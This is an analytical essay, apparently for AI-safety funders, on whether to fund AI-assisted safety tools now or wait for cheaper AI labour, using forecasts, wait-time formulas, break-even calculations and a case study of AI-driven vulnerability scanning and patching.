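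Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that forecasters are now changing their minds too quickly and that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. The dispute hardly matters for a nearby date. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the simplest version of the controller proof would arrive after 8.5 months instead of 9, but the 95% version would arrive after 20 months instead of 28.

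### Giving each date a probability

A funder can combine all this in a short calculation:

months to wait = doublings × months per doubling + further delay

For each term, the funder picks a few values and says how likely each one is. For the controller proof, suppose the foundation chooses these:

- 2.6 doublings (40% likely), 5.0 if the utility turns out to need 80% reliability (30%), or 6.3 if the work is as messy as OpenAI's (30%);
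- 3.6 months per doubling (60%) or 7 months (40%);
- a further delay of 6 months or 18 months (equally likely).

It also keeps back a 10% chance that default supply never produces a suitable tool, perhaps because no vendor will sell to utilities. That leaves twelve combinations. The fastest one takes 9 + 6 = 15 months and has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 11%. Adding up the combinations gives the chance that the utility has a usable tool by the end of each year:

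| By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% |
| 2028 | 26% |
| 2029 | 60% |
| 2030 | 74% |
| 2031 | 85% |

If the university team would deliver in January 2030, there is about a 60% chance that the utility could already buy something equivalent.

The zero for 2027 is not credible, because it comes from using so few values. Fast progress has often surprised forecasters, so the foundation might move about five percentage points to 2027 from later years. It should also widen the range if it thinks the terms are linked. For example, slow progress in AI could make vendors slower to build products for utilities, so the bad cases would tend to occur together.

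The example with the Epoch index provides a check by a second method. It gave 16 months to 80% success, and adding the same delays gives September 2028 to September 2029, near the middle of the distribution. If the two methods had disagreed by several years, the foundation would have needed to find out why before relying on either.

The largest uncertainty in this example is how many doublings the task needs, and the foundation can reduce it cheaply by running its test on each major new model. Once a public model passes, the foundation only has to estimate the further delay of 6 to 18 months, which the utility can judge better than any forecaster.

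## Comparing the cost of building now with the cost of waiting

The foundation now has a range of dates on which a utility might be able to buy a proof-writing tool. It can pay the university team now, pay for the same work later when AI makes it cheaper, or leave it to default supply. If tools improve fast enough, a project that starts later can finish first.

### The wait calculation

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget and a very long computation should buy a computer. A machine bought this year will run at the same speed until the job ends, while one bought next year will be faster. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics applies to any job whose tools improve steadily.

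Suppose a job would take N months with today's tools, and the speed of the tools doubles every D months. A team that waits s months, and then works with the tools of that date, finishes after

finish = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

Waiting slightly longer delays the start but also shortens the job. Each extra month of waiting removes roughly a fraction 1/t of the job's length at that point, where t = D ÷ ln 2. The saving is larger than the delay only while the job is longer than t months. So if N is less than t, the team should start at once. If N is greater, the team should wait until the job has shrunk to t months:

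N × 2^(−s/D) = t

best wait = t × ln(N ÷ t)

earliest finish = t × (1 + ln(N ÷ t))

In 1999 the computing power available at a given price doubled about every 18 months, so t, the time it took to grow by a factor of e, was about 26 months. For a job that would take 41.2 months on the computers available then, the best plan was to wait a year before buying computers and starting, which finished the job 3.25 months sooner than starting immediately.

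If AI doubles a team's speed every 12 months, t is 17.3 months. A 36-month project should then wait 12.7 months and will finish at month 30, six months sooner than if it had started immediately. A 12-month project should start now. The result for the longer project depends a lot on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | t | Best wait for a 36-month job | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.7 months | 12.3 months | Month 21 |
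| 12 months | 17.3 months | 12.7 months | Month 30 |
| 18 months | 26.0 months | 8.5 months | Month 34 |
| 24 months | 34.6 months | 1.3 months | Month 36 |

It would be a mistake to use METR's 3.6-month doubling time here, because it describes the length of task a model can complete, which can grow much faster than a team's speed on a whole project. It would give a t of 5.2 months, and the foundation would postpone almost everything. METR's experiment with a training script, in which a newer model nearly halved the time people needed, is closer to what the foundation needs, but it covered a single task. The foundation could ask the university team how long its last two or three similar jobs took and which models it used.

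Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to spaceships. Travellers may put off leaving for as long as they expect faster ships to overtake them, which Kennedy called an incentive trap. But he found that the total time to the destination, including the wait, has a minimum. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), with average growth of 1.4% a year, the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star is about 712 years after 2006. Anyone who waits beyond the best departure date arrives later, even though ships keep improving. The same calculation gives a funder a start date. The 36-month project should begin after 12.7 months, even if a company has just announced a new model.

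*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) fixes the deadline instead and asks when an AI developer should start training to get the most computation for its money. The best length for the run is 1/g years, the same quantity as t, where g is the yearly growth rate of the tools. That length was 3.6 years if only hardware improved and 1.2 years if software improved too. Epoch AI later updated the growth rates to threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, which gives 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

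Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that 95 training runs used chip models that were, on average, 2.5 years out of date. New chips came out only every year or two, and most runs were much shorter than that, so a small delay would usually have gained nothing. AI models also improve in jumps, though more often. A team should probably wait three weeks for a major release it knows is coming, but the decimal in "12.7 months" means very little.

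### Changing tools midway

The astronomer was stuck with one computer. A team that rents its AI models can switch to a better one on the day it comes out, and this changes the answer completely. If switching costs nothing and the team keeps all its earlier work, a project that starts now finishes after

t × ln(1 + N ÷ t)

The 36-month job then takes 19.5 months. Waiting saves only money and labour. It can never make such a project finish sooner, because the team won't have to do later what it completes in the meantime.

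| Plan for a 36-month job, with speed doubling every 12 months | Finish | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep today's tools | Month 36 | 36 |
| Wait 12.7 months, then keep the tools of that date | Month 30 | 17.3 |
| Wait 29.4 months, then keep the tools of that date | Month 36 | 6.6 |
| Start now, always use the latest tools | Month 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Wait 12 months, then always use the latest tools | Month 24.3 | 12.3 |

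A funder in no hurry might like the third plan, which finishes no later than the first and needs less than a fifth of the work. If the capability is urgent, the fourth plan is clearly best. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) similarly suggests that scientists may want to start an ambitious project now in the hope that more capable agents will be able to finish it.

Most projects can keep some of their early work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* recalled that the Human Genome Project switched to its rival's sequencing method partway through, and that both projects finished their first drafts at about the same time. The university team could not move a fine-tuned model's weights to a new base model, but it could reuse its practice problems, specifications and tests, so it should work on those first and fine-tune as late as possible.

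Sevilla and colleagues also point out that developers who rent chips have a reason to wait until near the deadline and then use many at once. The same reasoning applies to renting AI agents. If a proof breaks into forty separate lemmas, the foundation could buy nearly all the agent work in the last few weeks. This wouldn't work if each lemma depended on the one before.

Some work will take just as long with better models, so it should begin during any wait. Suppose the first 12 of the project's 36 months must go to getting access to a utility's engineering drawings and agreeing with its staff on which states of the grid are dangerous. If the team starts now, it finishes this part at month 12. The tools are twice as fast by then, so the 24 months of proof work take 12, and the project ends at month 24. If the foundation postpones everything by a year, the project ends at month 30.

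*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* similarly suggests that safety researchers waiting for better models could write a detailed plan for an engineering-heavy project, work on smaller projects that are already feasible, and adapt their code and habits to AI agents. The post quotes Ryan Greenblatt's rather optimistic guess that AIs might make safety researchers three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another, with about half the benefit lost to integration delays and other difficulties. Preparation could reduce that loss.

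### Which research can wait

In *You should delay engineering-heavy research* (January 2025), Paleka resolved not to work on a bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now. He suggested that researchers assume coding time will fall by, say, 50% each year. Before starting any significant technical work, they would then write down why it has to be done this year if it would take a quarter of the engineering time in two years.

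A 50% fall each year corresponds to the 12-month doubling time used above, so t is 17.3 months. Few research papers take that long, so most would be finished sooner if started immediately. A 12-month project started two years later would take three months and end at month 27 instead of month 12. But Paleka's argument is about labour. Safety researchers usually have more ideas than time, and they can spend the nine months saved on something that can't wait.

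He tested the rule on five papers he had contributed to in 2024. He thought three of them were well timed:

- a method for stealing part of a commercial language model, because researchers should generally report security flaws promptly;
- a survey of open problems in AI safety, which other researchers used as a reference;
- a paper on how models refuse harmful requests, which led to useful work by others.

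The other two took a lot of engineering time. One described a competition in attacking and defending models that were soon out of date, and he thought a 2026 version would be cheaper and more relevant. The other tested AI forecasters for consistency before good forecasting bots existed, and he wrote that a quick 15-page paper might have been better than the 56 pages he and his colleagues wrote. He concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, although his comments clearly fault only these two.

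Paleka's view of his own papers is weak evidence, and it leaves out some relevant considerations, such as whether another group would have published the same result. In the case of the model-stealing paper, another group did so a week later. But a funder could easily repeat the exercise with its last twenty grants, and would learn more from doing so than from a general argument about AI progress.

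Funders can also use Paleka's exceptions. He would still promptly do work that finds security flaws, removes an obstacle for other researchers, or teaches skills that will stay valuable. He would also do studies of current AI systems that inform policy, and demonstrations that draw researchers to a new problem, but only with a credible plan for reaching the right people, because both take time to have any influence.

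One commenter worried that researchers who save their effort for a final sprint might misjudge the moment and start too late. The funder can limit this risk by setting the start date in advance.

### What a head start has to be worth

Saving labour is not enough to justify a delay if the capability would have done a lot of good in the meantime. A grant for an early capability is worth making if

value per month × expected head start + lasting value > cost + spillover harm + net value of the best other use of the money

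The value per month is how much better off people are for each month they have the capability early. Lasting value is whatever remains useful after the default date, such as a dataset or a trained team. It can fade, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this by letting safety knowledge lose value as AI capabilities advance. The last term has to be the net value of the best alternative, meaning what it would achieve minus what it would cost, because otherwise the funder counts the same money twice.

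A hypothetical project costs £18 million and delivers after 24 months. Default supply has a 30% chance of arriving only at month 48, and otherwise arrives by month 24. The expected head start is therefore 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 months. If we leave out the other terms for now, each month of head start must be worth at least £18 million ÷ 7.2 = £2.5 million to justify the cost.

| Assumptions | Expected head start | Break-even value per month |
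|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of late default supply | 7.2 months | £2.5m |
| 10% chance of late default supply | 2.4 months | £7.5m |
| 30% chance, and the project delivers six months late | 5.4 months | £3.3m |
| 30% chance, and the project has a 60% chance of working | 4.3 months | £4.2m |
| 30% chance, six months late, 60% chance of working | 3.2 months | £5.6m |

An ordinary delay and a realistic chance of failure more than double the break-even value, even if the forecast of AI progress stays the same. The remaining terms can also change it. With £4 million of lasting value, £1 million of spillover harm and an alternative grant with a net value of £6 million, the break-even value in the first row rises from £2.5 million to (18 + 1 + 6 − 4) ÷ 7.2 = £2.9 million.

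The best alternative to building now may be to start the same project a year later. Suppose the 24-month schedule already assumes that the team will keep switching to better models, which double its speed every year. If the team started a year later, it would deliver at about month 28, after 16 months of work, which would cost about £12 million at the same monthly rate. Starting now costs £6 million more and gains about 1.2 months of expected head start, at a little over £5 million per month. So even a funder who values a month of head start at £4 million, well above the break-even value of £2.5 million, would do better to wait.

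For the controller proof, the foundation can use its whole range of default dates. If the university team delivers in January 2030, the cases where a commercial tool arrives later give an expected head start of 3.4 months. The foundation also allowed a 10% chance that no suitable tool ever arrives. In that case, the head start lasts only until the team's model stops being useful for lack of updates. If the model lasts three years, this case adds 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 months, for a total of 7.0 months.

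About half of the expected head start therefore comes from a 10% figure that the foundation more or less guessed. Before relying on that number, the foundation should ask a few software vendors whether they would sell to utilities. The utility also has to approve the team's tool, as it would a commercial one. If approval takes six months, the total falls to 5.6.

The value per month is usually the hardest term to estimate. For the utility, an estimate might start with the cost of the engineers' time the tool saves, but a month could be worth far more if attackers have just acquired a new capability.

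### Paying for a pilot first

A funder could start by spending £1 million of the £18 million on a six-month pilot, run its test on the models released in that time, and then decide whether to continue. This is valuable because the funder keeps the option of not spending the rest.

Assume the pilot contributes nothing to the main project, which still costs £18 million and now delivers at month 30. If default supply comes at month 48, the head start is 18 months instead of 24. The expected net gain depends on how well the pilot shows whether default supply will be early or late:

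| Plan | If a month is worth £2.5m | If a month is worth £4m |
|---|---|---|
| Commit £18m now | £0 | £10.8m |
| Pilot first, with an 80% chance of a correct forecast | £3.0m | £9.4m |
| Pilot first, with a certain forecast | £7.1m | £15.2m |

When the decision is close, running even an imperfect pilot is better than committing without one. At the higher delay cost of £4 million a month, the pilot is worth running only if its forecast is right at least 85% of the time.

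The pilot looks much better if the main project can use its results. Suppose the pilot covers the first six months of the work, so that delivery stays at month 24 and the remaining cost falls to £17 million. The 80% forecast then gives a net gain of £15.6 million at £4 million a month. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, similarly argues that the advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the small start builds something that transfers to the full system. For the university team, a pilot that produces specifications and a test set would meet that condition, while fine-tuning a current model would probably leave little to build on.

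The same paper describes a "waiting paradox": faster progress makes AI more valuable to a company, but also gives the company more reason to delay any commitment it can't reverse. Safety funders have the same problem, which could lead them to postpone the same grant every year. A pilot with a fixed end date would at least force them to make a decision about the grant.

### Saving money to buy AI labour later

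If AI will soon do much of the work that grants now pay for, donors could save their money and buy AI labour when it is better and cheaper. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra, who had led technical AI safety grantmaking at what is now Coefficient Giving, said large funders should prepare for such a shift. They could keep testing whether AI can do their grantees' work, and record spending on AI separately to see whether its share is growing as planned.

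Cotra saw two main obstacles. An AI company might keep its best models for its own use, or it might charge too much for them because it would rather use its chips to train the next model. Funders can partly insure against high prices by owning chips, or shares in companies such as Nvidia that gain when chips become expensive. But chips are of little use without permission to run the latest models on them. Cotra guessed that the leading companies would at first compete closely enough to keep selling access.

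Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for saving on a large scale in Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think a donor's investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that donors should spend most of the money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Organisations now struggle to grow because hiring is difficult, but AI workers could remove that difficulty by then.

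Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that large donors should save less than MacAskill proposes. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, his draft suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30–50%. It notes that future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of this year's funding. If that money instead grows tenfold while annual giving reaches $1 trillion, it will provide 1% of a year's funding.

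By this measure, giving now has 50 times the effect. But a donor's share of the total only matters that much if good uses for extra money run out quickly. They may run out quickly for grants to human researchers, since there are few researchers to fund. AI labour might absorb far larger sums, in which case $10 billion would still buy a great deal, however much other donors were spending.

A better argument from Manifund is that organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and donors need time to learn from their mistakes. MacAskill similarly worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up. He also agrees that the best grants now often let donors give more effectively later. Manifund thinks most ordinary grants already do this.

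Saving also leaves people exposed to anything that goes wrong in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers when to pause AI development so that safety research can catch up. In one of its scenarios, the best time to pause is when AI first automates coding, even if research becomes three times as productive later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who choose once a decade between funding research and investing. In the model, if they have funded too little research by the time human-level AI arrives, humanity goes extinct and their savings are worth nothing.

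MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A donor with $50,000 can probably still find a good grant that would otherwise go unfunded, and doesn't need to wait until AI workers make it possible to spend billions.

The university's foundation can apply each argument to a different part of the proposal. Checked specifications require months of discussion with grid engineers, so the foundation should pay for the specifications now. It can postpone spending most of the proof search budget, even if its investments earn nothing. If prices keep falling as fast as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, agent work that costs $1 million today will cost about $100,000 in a year.

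## When a few months' head start makes the world safer

In the break-even calculations, the funder has to judge what a month of head start is worth. That depends most on whether the tool protects people from something AI is about to make possible.

### Having the defence before the danger

The case for building early depends on how fast AI is changing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that a few months can now separate very different levels of capability. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons more than triple in six months. A government office using agents six months behind the best models would be limited to tasks about a third as long.

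A small speed-up can also change the order in which capabilities arrive. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want AI to automate safety research before it automates capabilities research, so that safety methods can keep up with more complex systems. They add that a tool may have to arrive well before the danger, because others need time to build further protections on it. In March 2025 they thought perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on applications like these.

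Suppose a funder can bring a protective tool forward from January 2029 to October 2028, and thinks the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in a three-year period around those dates. The chance that the danger arrives in the three months between those dates is 3 ÷ 36, or about 8%. If having the tool first would prevent £500 million of damage, the head start is worth about £42 million, or £14 million a month. That is well above the break-even value of £2.5 million a month in the earlier example. If having the tool first would prevent only £50 million of damage, the head start is worth £1.4 million a month, which is below break-even, so the project isn't worth funding.

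The funder therefore needs to forecast when the danger will arrive, as well as when the tool would arrive without its funding. The two dates are often linked, because the same frontier model can make both the attack and the defence possible. Defenders and attackers then get the skill at about the same time by default, and a head start gives defenders time to prepare.

### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

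An AI model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. Suppose water utilities' software has 600 serious flaws, and attackers will be able to find them with AI from January 2028. With a good AI tool, the software's maintainers can check and repair 100 flaws a month. By default, they would also get this tool in January 2028.

One way to measure the danger is in flaw-months, where one flaw that stays open for a month after attackers can find it counts as one. If n flaws are open when attackers start and the maintainers repair r a month, the last repair comes after n ÷ r months. On average, n ÷ 2 flaws are open during that time, so

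exposure = n² ÷ (2r)

| Situation | Flaws open when attackers start | Exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides get the skill in January | 600 | 1,800 |
| Maintainers get the tool three months early | 300 | 450 |
| The same, but the project also helps attackers start a month early | 400 | 800 |
| Maintainers get only a flaw finder early, and repair 20 a month until January | 540 | 1,458 |
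| No head start, but enough staff to repair 200 a month | 600 | 900 |

A three-month head start removes three-quarters of the exposure, but most of that benefit disappears if the early tool only finds flaws. If the funder releases the tool to everyone three months early, attackers get it too, and the maintainers gain no time.

Counting flaw-months may also overstate the benefit of a short head start. An attacker may need only one open flaw, so a utility with 300 could be almost as easy to attack as one with 600. To make the utility much safer, the maintainers would have to repair the most dangerous flaws first or have enough time to repair nearly all of them.

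### What happened when defenders went first

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in 2026. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which let a small group of organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to look for flaws in important software. In August, Anthropic made the model's successor available in its code-scanning product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The first group was therefore about four and a half months ahead of other customers, but its lead over attackers is much less clear.

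Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), a security project. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The number of flaws without a known patch tripled to 4,458, which would take almost four years to clear at 100 patches a month.

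VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers later patched, whether or not they replied to the report. Most of the 37,966 findings had not yet reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first, which Anthropic calls the slowest step.

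VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone, but it is right about the burden on maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found one minor flaw among them. They later rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service. That service has sent nearly 5,000 reports that no human had checked to projects that asked for them, so the maintainers have to check them.

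VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because fixing flaws early would also keep the number exploited low.

Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, checks every AI finding and adds a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of those Anthropic reported. The comparison isn't quite fair, since KIberschutz is tiny and works with different software, but it still suggests that a funder could achieve more by paying people to check and repair flaws than by paying for a better flaw finder.

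A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves users less time to install the patch. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends installing patches automatically where the risk of an outage is acceptable, because "delay is now the primary risk". A utility that tests every update for two months before installing it could lose most of a three-month head start.

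### Why an early start may gain nothing

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that strong and lasting speed-ups are hard to achieve. They think a project can still be worthwhile if its head start comes at a crucial time, or if early progress makes later progress faster. They also discuss several ways even a small head start could disappear.

Companies may already be filling the best gaps, or a funder's money may drive private money away. A start-up might drop its plan for a patch-checking tool when it hears about a free one, and a year later users would have about what they would have had anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that funders rely on the market's slowness to adjust, choose applications with little commercial appeal, or show that an application is valuable so that companies follow. ARIA's plan to have AI companies train on its open toolkit depends on companies following in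 this way.

In code security, companies built tools too quickly to leave funders much of a head start. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* reports that OpenAI launched its own security tool in late 2025, and that Amazon and Microsoft already used AI agents internally to find and repair flaws. By April 2026, Anthropic's customers could open a coding session directly from a finding and apply the fix there (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A funder who started a two-year project on finding flaws in 2025 would have finished too late.

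Choosing neglected applications works better, because markets do little for some users. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, argues that markets supply safety well when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk. After three Comet airliners crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. He expects markets to do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure. A flaw in a free software library can harm people who have never heard of it, and the library's maintainers may have no customers to pay for repairs. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that open-source security needs sustained investment. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for it, but The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes the money as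 credits, which wouldn't directly pay for a maintainer's time.

Automation may also make the funded work trivially easy to repeat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's answer is to choose work that is slower to automate. The security example suggests another answer, which is that work can do good before it becomes easy to repeat. If a later model could write a patch for a few pence, the tool that wrote the original patch has lost its value, but the patch has already protected its users.

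Finally, AI may change so much that the work becomes irrelevant. To reduce this risk, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend aiming for benefits in the near future, which is easier to predict, and building things that many kinds of model can use, such as a good dataset rather than a scaffold made for one model. They think even a scaffold that the next model makes obsolete can be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period or produces useful data. But companies are also most likely to be working on whatever will be useful soon, so a funder who aims for near-term benefits is more likely to duplicate their work.

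The projects that avoid all three objections are mostly small or reusable. They include a six-month effort to repair neglected software before a powerful model becomes widely available, and a dataset that each new model can learn from. Preparing users is another good candidate, because a utility that has already agreed how it will test and install AI-written patches can benefit from whichever company's model is best. A two-year project to build a scaffold for customers who can pay is open to all three objections.

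### How much spillover is acceptable

A protective tool may also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI progress were slightly slower.

Suppose a project delivers an automated negotiation tool three months early but also brings very advanced AI forward by one day. The project is harmful on balance only if bringing advanced AI forward by a month does more than 90 times as much harm as having the tool for an extra month does good. A project that delivers a general research agent three months early but brings advanced AI forward by a month is harmful on balance if that ratio exceeds three.

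Nobody can measure such effects precisely, and even their direction may be unclear. As Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note, a successful negotiation tool could add to excitement about AI and attract investment, but it could also draw talented people away from work on more capable models.

Funders can design projects to limit spillover. Developers will train towards benchmarks, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advise choosing ones on which higher scores bring less improvement in other skills. Another option is to control access. Anthropic's scanning customers receive the findings of Mythos 5 but can't use it directly, which makes the model harder to turn into a weapon.

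Sharing some tools may do no harm. Forethought argues that a country could benefit if its rival also had AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties. It would accept slightly more danger from risky capabilities in return for more of the helpful ones, though it admits that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

### The case for slower progress

People who want slower AI progress have reason to distrust such estimates. Nielsen, like many others, argues that some past safety work plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence and may have done harm. AI companies often say they need to build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this claim when the goal is to align a particular system, but he thinks the same work will probably lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

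Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think slowing dangerous applications should be part of the effort, but consider it less promising than speeding up helpful ones. Anyone can build a useful tool without asking permission, and most people will welcome it. Slowing a technology means opposing people who want it, and if some developers stop, others may take their place.

Nielsen thinks this kind of argument, which Bostrom also made in 2002, gives up on restrictions too easily. He points out that locks are useful even though they don't stop a determined burglar. He also says that public opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or delayed some technologies by making them more expensive, without an outright ban.

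Most funders, such as a foundation with £1 million, can't slow the leading AI companies much, but they can, without anyone's agreement, decline to pay for work that might help those companies. A funder can also go ahead alone, a risk that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't discuss. If nine out of ten funders reject a risky tool, the most optimistic one can still release it. A funder who learns that others have turned down a project because of spillover should find out why before going ahead.

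### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

The ordering argument assumes that funders can tell which technologies protect people. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the most systematic account of differential technological development, under a new name. They say the approach requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing when it arrives relative to others. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, and use low-emission energy as their main example.

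In a summary of an earlier version, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* (2022), they divide technologies into four categories. If the risk-increasing technology is an AI model that can attack software, the other three could look like this:

- a safety technology changes the model itself, for example by training it to refuse to write attacks;
- a defensive technology leaves the model alone and protects its targets, for example through faster patching;
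- a substitute gives people a similar benefit with less risk, for example a scanner that delivers findings without access to the model.

Nielsen doubts that people can apply such labels reliably. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because superintelligence might help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Few people would now call building superintelligence a protective measure. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different views.

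His criticism applies mainly to long-term predictions. He thinks it is often reasonably clear whether a current technology raises or lowers risk, and gives fire-resistant building materials as an example. A funder considering a nine-month patching project knows which programs need repair and who will use them, so it has less to foresee than Bostrom did. But even over nine months, the effect of tools that find flaws is ambiguous, because it depends on who gets them.

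### A model of early safety research

The economist Li Gan has built a mathematical model in which safety work does more good if it comes early. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), one AI company divides its computing power between making models more capable, researching safety and serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to AI that outperforms the top human experts. At any moment, the danger is

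hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from each month spent at the current level of capability, k is the risk from each step to a higher level, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later risk but doesn't reduce the risk already incurred.

In the main scenario, Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development. A discovery that halved all later danger would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 50% if it came at the start and to 58% if it came at the midpoint, so a late discovery would still be very valuable.

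Gan also compares two plans that burden customers equally. If the company devotes a steady 14.8% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 57.7%. If it starts at 25.8% and later drops to 5%, the chance is 52.1%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Gan chose the shape of the danger curve, and in the main scenario safety knowledge never goes out of date and the danger ends after the last milestone. Spending early could also become worse than spending later if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that AI might make safety researchers three and then ten times as fast, which suggests this could happen.

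Gan's model covers how a company uses its own computing power, so it is only indirect evidence about grants. An outside team would add to S only if AI companies used what it learned. Gan measures knowledge by how much it reduces danger, so a proof-writing model that nobody uses after a year would add little, however early it arrived. Spillover also matters here. If the company had to fix its plan in advance, not knowing how well safety research works would add at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in the main scenario, while not knowing whether that research also advances capabilities could add 5.9 points.

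### When a few months justify the cost

A short head start is most likely to be worth paying for if the project meets these conditions:

- The funder can name the danger and has some reason to expect it during the head start or soon afterwards.
- The intended users can put the tool to work within that time, including any checking, approval and installation.
- The tool helps defenders more than attackers, or the funder can control who gets it.
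- The protection outweighs any speed-up of AI in general, even on fairly pessimistic assumptions.
- The team can deliver on time.

If the funder can't say when the danger will come, the project needs to produce something lasting, such as repaired software or a dataset. A long approval delay is harder to make up for, because the head start may end before anyone uses the tool.

A grant to check and repair AI-found flaws in water-utility software could meet all five conditions, provided the utilities agree to install the patches quickly. The university team's proof-writing model would take three years to finish, and the strongest argument that it would provide a head start is that companies might never sell a suitable tool. To justify the model as an early defence, the team would have to name an attack its proofs would prevent, and the utility would have to start its approval process before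 the model was finished.

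## What to keep funding and what to fund instead

If the foundation turns down the university team's proof-writing model, it still has the money, and the utility still needs safe software. The safest use of the money is usually work that complements better models, such as the checked specifications in the original proposal. Several other kinds of work do this, and all of them can go out of date too.

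### Complements and how they lose their value

A better model can get more out of the same data, but someone has to collect the data first. ARIA set aside £5.4 million for its first applications teams, partly to collect such data. Data about slow or private events, such as how a grid behaved during rare faults, should keep its value longest, because a model can't generate it.

Training data for well-known safety problems is a worse investment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of their study of AI research agents, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 reduce ten such problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 solely by creating training data. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. The comparison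 favours Sonnet 5 because it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final scores. Even so, a funder should hesitate to pay people to write such examples by hand.

Benchmarks become more important as AI takes over research, because agents need something to optimise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put AI agents to work on an open alignment problem and concluded that the bottleneck was moving from ideas and experiments to designing evaluations. One benchmark per problem isn't enough. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so their main experiments used three to five for each problem.

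Good benchmarks can be cheap. Metaculus offered only $50,000 in prizes for its spring tournament, and no developer can train on the answers to questions about the future. But its comparison of bots with professional forecasters is becoming a less useful measure of progress, because the best bots are now roughly level with the professionals.

The closest examples of grants for specifications are ARIA's cybersecurity grants of about £2.5–3.5 million, though these also pay for building the software. Later models will probably draft most specifications from manuals and drawings, and a specification loses its value when the utility replaces the controller. The foundation should therefore ask for a record of why the engineers consider each state dangerous, which they can reuse for the next controller.

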